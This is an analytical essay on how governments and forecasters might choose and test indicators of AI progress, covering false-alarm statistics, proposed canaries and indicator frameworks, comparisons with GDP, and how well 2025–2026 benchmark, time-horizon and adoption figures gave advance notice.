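Every indicator added to a list adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of twenty independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring the overall rate back to 5%, the user would have to cut each indicator's rate to about 0.26%, usually by raising its threshold, which makes it miss more real events.

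Another option is to wait for several alarms. By chance, three or more of the twenty will go off in 7.5% of years, and four or more in 1.6%. If each indicator detects a real event only half the time, four or more will still go off in 99.9% of real cases. These figures hold only if the indicators' errors are unrelated. If one flaw can set off all twenty alarms, waiting for several doesn't protect against false alarms. The rule also works poorly for the minister's list, because a real event that follows one route may set off only one alarm.

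A long list also lets readers pick the number they like. If twenty equally good estimates of how fast a capability index is rising are scattered around a true pace of 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 3, the highest will typically be about 21 and the lowest about 9. An enthusiast can quote the highest and a sceptic the lowest without either making anything up. Announcing the indicators and their weights in advance makes this harder.

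Attention is limited too. An official who spends 15 minutes a month on each of forty charts needs ten hours a month for them all, and will probably soon stop looking at most of them. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) criticised projects that tracked AI progress for not systematically trying to identify which measures mattered most for what might come next.

### Milestones and what depends on them

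Cremer and Whittlestone called their early-warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air, though others had used the word before them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article that proposed three canaries for AGI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots could do the third within a few years. According to the summary, the article offered these as possible signs that it was time to start paying attention, which leaves open what to conclude if only one appears.

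Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a way to work out such relationships. Experts list the milestones on the way to an event, then draw an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries are milestones that many arrows leave from, or bottlenecks that lie on the only path to something important.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone took interviews in which 25 experts had named the main limitations of machine learning, and turned each limitation into a milestone. The resulting map suggested three canaries for human-level AI. One was a way of representing inputs as separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as intentions. They drew the arrows between milestones themselves and considered the map far from definitive.

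They preferred a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they thought missing a major change would be worse than spending a little too much on monitoring. This is reasonable because they wanted canaries to prompt research and public debate, including assessments by the citizens a technology would affect, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm. The same threshold would be a poor choice for a rule that shut down a company's training runs.

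Their canaries are hard to check, however. Cremer and Whittlestone expected the recombinable representations to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become good at both, but there was no widely recognised moment when they acquired such representations. They may have acquired them unnoticed, or they may not have needed them. Either way, someone watching for that milestone would have had little warning of these abilities. Indicators that track a mechanism instead of what a system can do usually carry this risk.

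### Indicators that separate two futures

Steve Newman, a software engineer, started from the disagreement about when AGI will arrive in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. He wrote the slowest and fastest scenarios he could defend, then looked for differences between them. In the slow scenario, models keep improving at well-defined problems with clear answers, AI makes researchers at AI labs about twice as productive, and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. In the fast scenario, computing power substitutes for scarce data and talent, but even then Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 unless several other things went well.

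This method excludes some impressive results. Scores on mathematics benchmarks rise in both scenarios, so a higher score alone is weak evidence for either. Newman's list has about ten entries, including these:

- Reasoning improves on tasks that have no clear right answer.
- Models can do work that means searching through a company's own material, such as drafting its next marketing campaign.
- AI agents work for hours in open settings such as the internet, and resist attempts to trick them.
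- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- A breakthrough as important as reasoning models arrives about once a year.

Newman thinks most of these must happen together. In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all by the end of 2026. Slow progress on one or two would not rule out that scenario, because AI's speed and breadth of knowledge might compensate, but slow progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. He gives less weight to slow adoption caused by regulation or vested interests, as long as AI development itself is not slowed.

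One commenter objected that the requirements may have a common cause. In 2015, a researcher might have expected a system like ChatGPT to take decades, because it seemed to need separate breakthroughs in parsing, word meaning, world knowledge and more. In the commenter's view, larger models delivered all of these at once. Although a shared cause makes a set of estimates less informative, it makes a list of joint requirements more likely to be met in full. If ten requirements each have an 80% chance of being met and are unrelated, the chance of meeting all ten is 11%. If they all depend on the same cause, it is 80%.

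Other comments concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which was not on the list. Newman thought this was the most important question, but he left it out because the public might not be able to see the answer. One commenter gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make a laboratory's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast, and thought scaling up existing methods could be enough. Another expected a factor of two at most, because researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

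Part of their disagreement involves a formula known as Amdahl's law. If researchers spend half their time waiting and half writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, their output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The first commenter replied that teams would reorganise to wait less. Data on faster coding would not settle this, since both commenters could accept it. It would be more useful to measure what share of their time researchers spend waiting, and whether that share is falling.

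The entry on breakthroughs fails the clairvoyance test because people can disagree about what counts as one even after the fact. A commenter listed seven breakthroughs between about 2015 and 2024, from a change in network design to the training method behind reasoning models. Newman conceded that he had not defined "breakthrough" and that his estimates of how many were needed were rough. In a later reply, he judged that the world was closer to his fast scenario than his slow one, but not fully in it, because models still lacked taste and high-level judgement.

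Another commenter offered a list that is easier to interpret. It names eight possible causes of slow progress, such as uncertain returns from scaling up new methods, and about thirty signs, each labelled with the causes it is evidence for or against. If the signs conflict, a reader can at least see which cause is in doubt.

### Disputed questions and trip wires

In RAND's April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues also began with disagreements, but they split the argument about AGI into separate questions and assigned a domain of indicators to each.

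| Domain | What to watch | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed to defeat memorisation | Whether current methods can produce general reasoning |
| AI research automation | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity and depth of adoption | How quickly capabilities change the economy |
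| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Whether returns to scale are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

Under this scheme, results that seem to conflict can be compatible. If reasoning scores rise and national productivity does not, the evidence favours the view that capable AI will spread slowly. Averaging the two results into "moderate progress" would hide this.

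Sarma and colleagues advise against turning such indicators into trip wires, thresholds that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

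The same report nevertheless recommends that planners revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself or does more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are consistent because meeting one of these concrete triggers starts a review but doesn't determine its result. A review takes little effort, so some false alarms are acceptable. Such a trigger may soon matter, because METR's November 2026 results reportedly show that the best models can do tasks of about a working week.

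A government can hold a review and then do nothing, whereas an automatic rule commits it to act even when acting is inconvenient. Sarma and colleagues accept this drawback of reviews because they doubt anyone can write the rule well enough.

Their table also needs frequent revision, because the tests used to answer its questions will become outdated before the questions do. The table's summary of current AI places models well below experts on FrontierMath, but by September GPT-6 Astra had almost completed the hardest tier.

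### Scales based on human abilities

The OECD wanted a framework that would stay useful as new tests replace old ones, so it based its AI Capability Indicators on human psychology. It considered tracking work tasks instead, but the economy has thousands of them and most combine several abilities. It chose nine scales covering language, social interaction, creativity, vision and other abilities, including physical ones. A draft scale for consciousness appears in the OECD's technical report but not in the published set.

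Each scale has five levels. Level 1 stands for problems that AI has solved, and level 5 for performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 others reviewed them in late 2024. The scales rely on expert judgement where no good test exists, as with much of social interaction and creativity.

The OECD's framework rates AI on each ability at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably, and strength in one part of an ability can't make up for failure in another. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, GPT-4o received level 3 for language. The framework gives no overall score, so readers see an uneven profile and have to judge which abilities matter for their decision.

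This design has two weaknesses as a source of early warning. Five levels are so coarse that a model can improve a great deal without changing its rating. The ratings also go out of date quickly, since those published in June 2025 described AI as of November 2024 and were not due for a first update until early 2026. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 3 may not mean the same thing on every scale. The OECD acknowledges this inconsistency and plans regular reviews, a monthly expert survey and new tests for levels that lack them.

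The scales are more useful to a labour ministry when connected to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's capabilities with what each occupation requires. It finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap between AI's capabilities and the job's requirements. The OECD does not present this as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

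In effect, each occupation has its own weights, which avoids a dispute over a single set for all of them. But the total shortfall can still mislead. AI might be one level short on each of four scales for one job and four levels short on a single scale for another. Both totals are four, but ordinary progress could soon close the first gap, while the second might need a breakthrough.

### Evidence from inside the companies

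In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton summarise proposals that Ajeya Cotra of METR made in a podcast interview. Cotra focuses on one event, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. The loop would begin inside AI companies, which usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so the public could learn of it late. Cotra therefore wants companies to report their best internal scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, whether or not they have released anything.

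Cotra considers real productivity more important than any benchmark. Company leaders like to announce how much of their code AI writes, but she would rather know what share of code changes AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, since people have little part in writing or reviewing those changes. Separate figures for writing and reviewing are not enough to calculate this share. If AI mostly writes 80% of the changes and mostly reviews 50%, it could be doing both for anywhere from 30% to 50% of them. She would also track how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI.

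Cotra's other sources are randomised trials and a forecasting panel. The trials have given mixed results so far, including METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers. She sees this as a reason to run more and larger trials, ideally including some by companies when they introduce new tools to their own staff. The panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 100 to 200 experts and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions, such as whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. It also records their reasons, so readers can later see whose view of the world was accurate.

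Most of these figures belong to companies that may not want to share them. An intermediary could publish an industry average, but Cotra thinks there are too few leading companies for that to keep their data anonymous. With three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the average of its two rivals. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, as central banks do with other banks. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the data quickly or raise a credible alarm alone, and compares this arrangement to a pandemic in which only governments can see the infection data. She favours publication, partly because outside researchers still need to work out which indicators are informative. Publication would also make the figures easier to boast about, and a company could raise the share of its code that is both written and reviewed by AI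 by reviewing less carefully.

### The same dispute about GDP

Economists have argued for decades about whether to rely on one salient indicator, gross domestic product (GDP), or on many. GDP adds up the market value of what a country produces. Its weights are better justified than those of any AI index, because market prices reflect what buyers will pay. AI indexes have no comparable prices to determine how many points in translation are worth one point in coding. But prices leave out much that people value, and some harmful things raise GDP, such as traffic jams, which increase spending on fuel.

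In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reported to the French government on alternatives to GDP. It recommended shifting emphasis from production to people's well-being, and listed eight dimensions of well-being, including health, education, political voice and security. It also recommended measuring separately whether present well-being could last. It argued that combining the two measurements would be like giving a driver one gauge that added the car's speed to the fuel left in the tank.

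The commission recognised that a dashboard lacks the appeal of a single headline figure. It did not reject summary measures, and asked statistical offices to publish the data others would need to build indexes with different weights. Sen had faced the same problem in the late 1980s, when he thought one number would be too crude to represent human development. Mahbub ul Haq, who ran the United Nations project, persuaded him that only another single number could draw attention away from national income. The resulting Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy. It attracts readers, and the UN publishes it with detailed tables that show what it leaves out.

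A composite also makes sense for comparing and ranking. The OECD declined to merge its nine capability scales, but it combines many indicators of countries' AI ecosystems in *The OECD.AI Index* (2026).

### Headline numbers with others behind them

An AI version of the Human Development Index would use one or a few well-known numbers as the headline for a larger set of indicators. A government could choose the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon as a headline the cabinet can remember, while specialists in each ministry track the indicators for the problems AI could cause in their area. The weak point is that the specialists' findings may not reach ministers. If specialists find that office hiring has collapsed while the headline number has barely moved, they need an agreed way to report this to ministers.

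A second mixed design uses three indicators instead of a large set. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, follows the time horizon, coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) and AI companies' revenue. These measure different stages between AI capabilities and their effects, and they can mislead for different reasons. Leaked test answers can lengthen the time horizon, but they don't increase revenue. Revenue can rise because a company sells more of an old model, which would not affect the horizon.

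With three numbers that are each either rising or flat, there are only eight possible patterns, so a forecaster can decide beforehand what each would mean. Twenty numbers have more than a million. Three of the eight show how this works:

| Horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Flat | Flat | Models are improving on test tasks more than in real work |
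| Rising | Rising | Flat | Programmers benefit before other customers, or competition is cutting prices |
| Flat | Flat | Rising | Customers are catching up with what AI could already do, or the horizon test has reached its limit |

A small group like this suits forecasters and investors, who want to know the overall pace and need to notice when one measure goes wrong. But two of its three numbers are mainly about software, so it could miss a dangerous advance in biology or persuasion. A headline number with a larger set of indicators beneath it suits a government with many departments, and a single number suits a journalist or voter who will remember only one.

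Security agencies and laboratories need a separate test for each danger, and they should not average the results, because one dangerous capability is enough to cause harm. They have to expect false alarms and employ people to investigate them. If twenty such tests each give a false alarm in 5% of years, there will be about one false alarm a year. That is manageable if an alarm starts an investigation, but very expensive if it automatically halts a product.

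## Whether the indicators give advance notice

An indicator leads an outcome only if its past values improve forecasts of that outcome. The comparison needs a baseline, because people can already forecast most series from their own history. Economists use a test named after the economist Clive Granger. They predict the outcome y from its own past,

y(t + h) = a + b × y(t) + error

and then fit the equation again with the indicator x added:

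y(t + h) = a + b × y(t) + c × x(t) + error

Here h is the lead time, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. If the second equation makes smaller errors than the first on dates outside the data used to fit them, x gives advance notice of y. Suppose an analyst predicts the share of firms using AI one year ahead and misses by 2 percentage points on average. Benchmark scores give advance notice of adoption if adding them brings the average miss below 2 points.

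A high correlation doesn't show that an indicator gives advance notice. Almost every AI series has risen since 2022, and any two rising series correlate. If a steady trend accounts for 95% of the variance in each of two series and the rest is unrelated noise, their correlation is 0.95, yet neither helps predict the other's departures from its trend.

The record is also short, with only sixteen quarters between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and November 2026. An indicator would be quite useful if its movements around its trend had a correlation of 0.5 with later movements in the outcome. But an analyst would need about 29 quarters of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual 5% significance level. If the indicator leads the outcome by two years, sixteen quarters provide only eight pairs of observations.

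Forecasts of AGI, the most contested outcome, can't yet be compared with an actual result. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past failed ones. They rate the robustness of compute trends and capital investment as high, continued scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, so a high rating is not evidence that a signal predicts when anything will happen.

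There is too little data for a proper test, so the best available evidence comes from published forecasts, experiments, and cases where an indicator and its outcome diverged.

### From compute to capability

Developers have to obtain chips before they can train a model, so compute should change before capability does. Epoch AI finds that models' general capability correlates strongly with training compute. It also correlates strongly with release date, which is easy to look up, so compute is useful only if it predicts capability better than release date does.

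Pre-training compute probably does predict benchmark performance among models of similar age. (Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.) Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and algorithms had little time to improve during that period. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark performance rises with pre-training compute, then applied the estimate to GPT-4.5, which had ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed as well as the trend predicted or slightly better.

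That support is weaker than it appears because GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, it rose seven- or eightfold in that time. GPT-4.5 should then have comfortably beaten a prediction based only on compute.

The same amount of training compute produces different results in models of different ages. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that accuracy rose with compute on two benchmarks, as expected, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older ones trained with the same amount. The analysis left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

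Earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke this pattern in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing it would have taken 10^27 operations of pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model.

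METR measured a longer time horizon for GPT-5 than for any earlier model, but someone forecasting from training compute alone would have expected it to be less capable than its predecessor. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the drop in training compute may have been temporary. It would still have misled a government that relied on training compute to warn it of more capable models.

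Training compute gives no advance notice of a model's abilities if outsiders can estimate it only after the model's release, when they could simply test the model. Data centres and chip orders are visible earlier, but they show only the total compute a company can use, which it can divide between training, experiments and serving customers as it likes.

Actual or expected progress in AI can also increase spending. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development. If good benchmark results persuade investors to pay for more chips, spending follows capability as well as preceding it. AI's record is too short to separate the two effects.

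### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

Benchmarks at least have numerical forecasts to check. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people about where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. About 73% of the forecasters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

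| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

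On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3, but the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened, so some respondents started from lower scores.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. The advantage was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9.

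"No change" is an easy baseline to beat when scores are rising fast, and a better one would extend each benchmark's own trend. Forecasters' explanations suggest that extending the trend would have helped on Cybench, where Epoch AI attributes part of the forecasting error to people who did not extrapolate. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, which is a prediction more about publicity than about AI.

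The forecasting error on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the benchmark as much as the forecasters' judgment. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since it put the error rate at 5–10% and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. However, OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the set. To reach the forecast 88%, a model would therefore probably have had to solve some flawed problems by luck or by having seen the answers.

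The close result on RE-Bench is partly due to chance. It is based on Gemini 3 Pro's performance on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

The 421 participants forecast only five benchmarks over one year. A good or bad year for developers affects all five, so the forecast errors are probably correlated. If their correlation is 0.7, the five benchmarks provide only about as much evidence as 1.3 uncorrelated ones.

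How accurately people forecast benchmark scores also did little to settle the argument about AGI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than people with longer timelines, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how closely those scores track the arrival of human-level machines.

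Other forecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. The AI Digest's forecasters volunteered, mainly through its newsletter and social media, and were unusually bullish. Their success in a year of fast progress could reflect that outlook as well as skill in reading trends.

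### Questions about danger

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy rating would too, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it had no answer.

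The three probabilities give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the error on weapons is informative. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Models could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with basic training. The forecasters doubted that models could do this, and they were wrong. Epoch AI adds that superforecasters and biology experts in another study drastically underestimated this kind of help.

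Forecasts of this kind are harder because a trend line exists only for tasks AI can already partly do. Erdil gives two older examples of forecasts that went wrong on tasks beyond that range. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come towards human level in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency, but deep learning soon disproved this.

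### When the pace changes

Extending a trend works until the pace changes, which is when advance notice would be most useful. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The six-month gap does not establish that the ECI is a leading indicator of time horizons, because it comes from a single change whose date is uncertain on both measures. The analysis also gave little warning. Its data include Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the change in the ECI.

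Horizons are also a problematic basis for forecasts because the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

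The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the acceleration in 2024 may come from the tasks. Later growth is harder to explain this way. On METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon's doubling time fell from about six months between those two models to under four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did, though this tests predictions for other tasks, not for later dates.

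### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included curves that readers could check within months. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5 on the forum LessWrong, where other users compared them with the scenario. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's steeper curve reached about four hours by the end of the year. The scenario also projected a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%.

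These were informal comments, but later figures support them. The best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was only 80.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

In November 2026, thezvi cited METR's study of Anthropic to put the speedup of AI research several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam put the length of real research tasks that AI can do inside OpenAI far behind it. Both could be right, because their assessments concern different quantities at different companies. But in the scenario, longer tasks and faster research are parts of one process. If research sped up while task length fell behind, a forecaster waiting for task length to reach the scenario's levels would have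 noticed the speedup late.

### From capability to economic effects

The AI Digest's forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects than about most benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The starting figure they saw, $4.7 billion, was partly out of date. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many expected would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

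The forecasters foresaw most of the rise in benchmark scores, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but experiments on productivity have had mixed results. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 trial at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so their own reports would have been a misleading indicator. A later METR trial suggested a speedup, but Mogensen and Stockton caution that problems with its method limit confidence in the result.

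A newer design could connect gains in capability to gains in productivity more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

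This is a large difference for two models released four months apart. However, it comes from one task with an easily measured result, and METR's research notes get less review than its full studies. If METR repeated the experiment with each new model, analysts could compare the speedups with benchmark scores and see whether one predicts the other.

AI's effect on software production can shrink from one stage to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A forecaster who expected releases to grow as fast as coding activity could have overestimated their growth sixfold. Writing code is only one part of making software, so faster coding probably leaves more work waiting for testing,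 review and decisions about what to build.

High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee good work in a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI is one small research organisation, but the result is informative because it also publishes the ECI.

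### How long the lag might be

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. That is about 6 points a year, and at that pace half of firms would be using AI in nearly five more years. New technologies seldom spread at a constant rate, so this is more a description of the current pace than a forecast.

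The figure counts a firm that has tried AI for one purpose the same as one that has reorganised around it. Sign-ups have a similar weakness. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but Sarma and colleagues also cite Danish research that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. That research predates the AI agents companies now use, so it is poor evidence about the agents' effects.

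Earlier technologies worked long before they changed the economy. Electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction. Hernandez and Brown similarly note that personal computers took about 30 years to reach half of American homes. One explanation is the "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time and money on training and reorganisation and see the gains only later. AI may spread faster because it runs on computers that firms already own, and very capable AI systems might help firms with adoption.

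These comparisons make it hard to test whether capability leads productivity. If the lag can be anything from two years to forty, flat productivity in 2026 is consistent with either a large effect that hasn't appeared yet or no effect. A forecaster who says that benchmark scores lead productivity should also say by what year the gains would have to appear.

### One indicator or many in 2026

The four best-documented measures differ on how fast AI progressed in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that progress on its cybersecurity tasks was faster than their earlier trend implied. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166, a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, which is close to the earlier pace of 15 points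 a year.

| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | What someone watching only this would have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | On trend | Progress is fast but steady, so existing plans can stand |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks | Above trend | AI is accelerating and defences need urgent work |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours in May, then anywhere from 11 to over 270 hours in June | Models can do long tasks, but nobody can tell how fast they are improving |
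| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | AI is spreading gradually and there is time to prepare |

Each conclusion is reasonable for some decisions and wrong for others. A security agency that followed only the ECI would have had no reason to treat cyberattacks as more urgent than before. A labour ministry that followed only the cyber tasks might have expected sudden job losses, though there was little sign of them in adoption figures. The ECI also did not show a difference between the leading models. Astra led overall and in mathematics, where it scored 170, but its software engineering score of 164 was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

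Time horizons were hard to interpret for about six months, until METR's longer task suite gave clearer results in November. Even then, the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The reading that is hardest to reconcile with the table came from inside Anthropic. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thezvi reports that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, but adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that hard to maintain. Progress on the ECI can therefore look steady or sharply faster depending on which models an analyst includes, and outsiders usually see only the released ones.

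People who follow AI closely were surprised. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's range starts at 1.3, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Anthropic had given some notice about six weeks earlier, when its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times. That estimate came from the company's own assessment, not from any of the four measures in the table.

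Following all four indicators would have shown that cybersecurity was moving differently from the general index and that adoption was slower than either. It wouldn't have shown in May whether the rapid progress in cybersecurity would soon spread to other abilities. The ECI of released models stayed on trend through September, so it didn't confirm that the cyber results were a sign of a general acceleration. For a security agency, though, the cyber results mattered whether or not the progress spread.

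Picking the right indicator is also easy in hindsight. With four indicators, one will often depart from its trend by chance, and someone can then say that it gave the warning. A fair test requires forecasters to state beforehand which indicator bears on which outcome. The AI Digest has opened another survey for 2026, which will add a second year of results. Organisers could also show an indicator to only a random half of the forecasters, then compare the two halves' errors.
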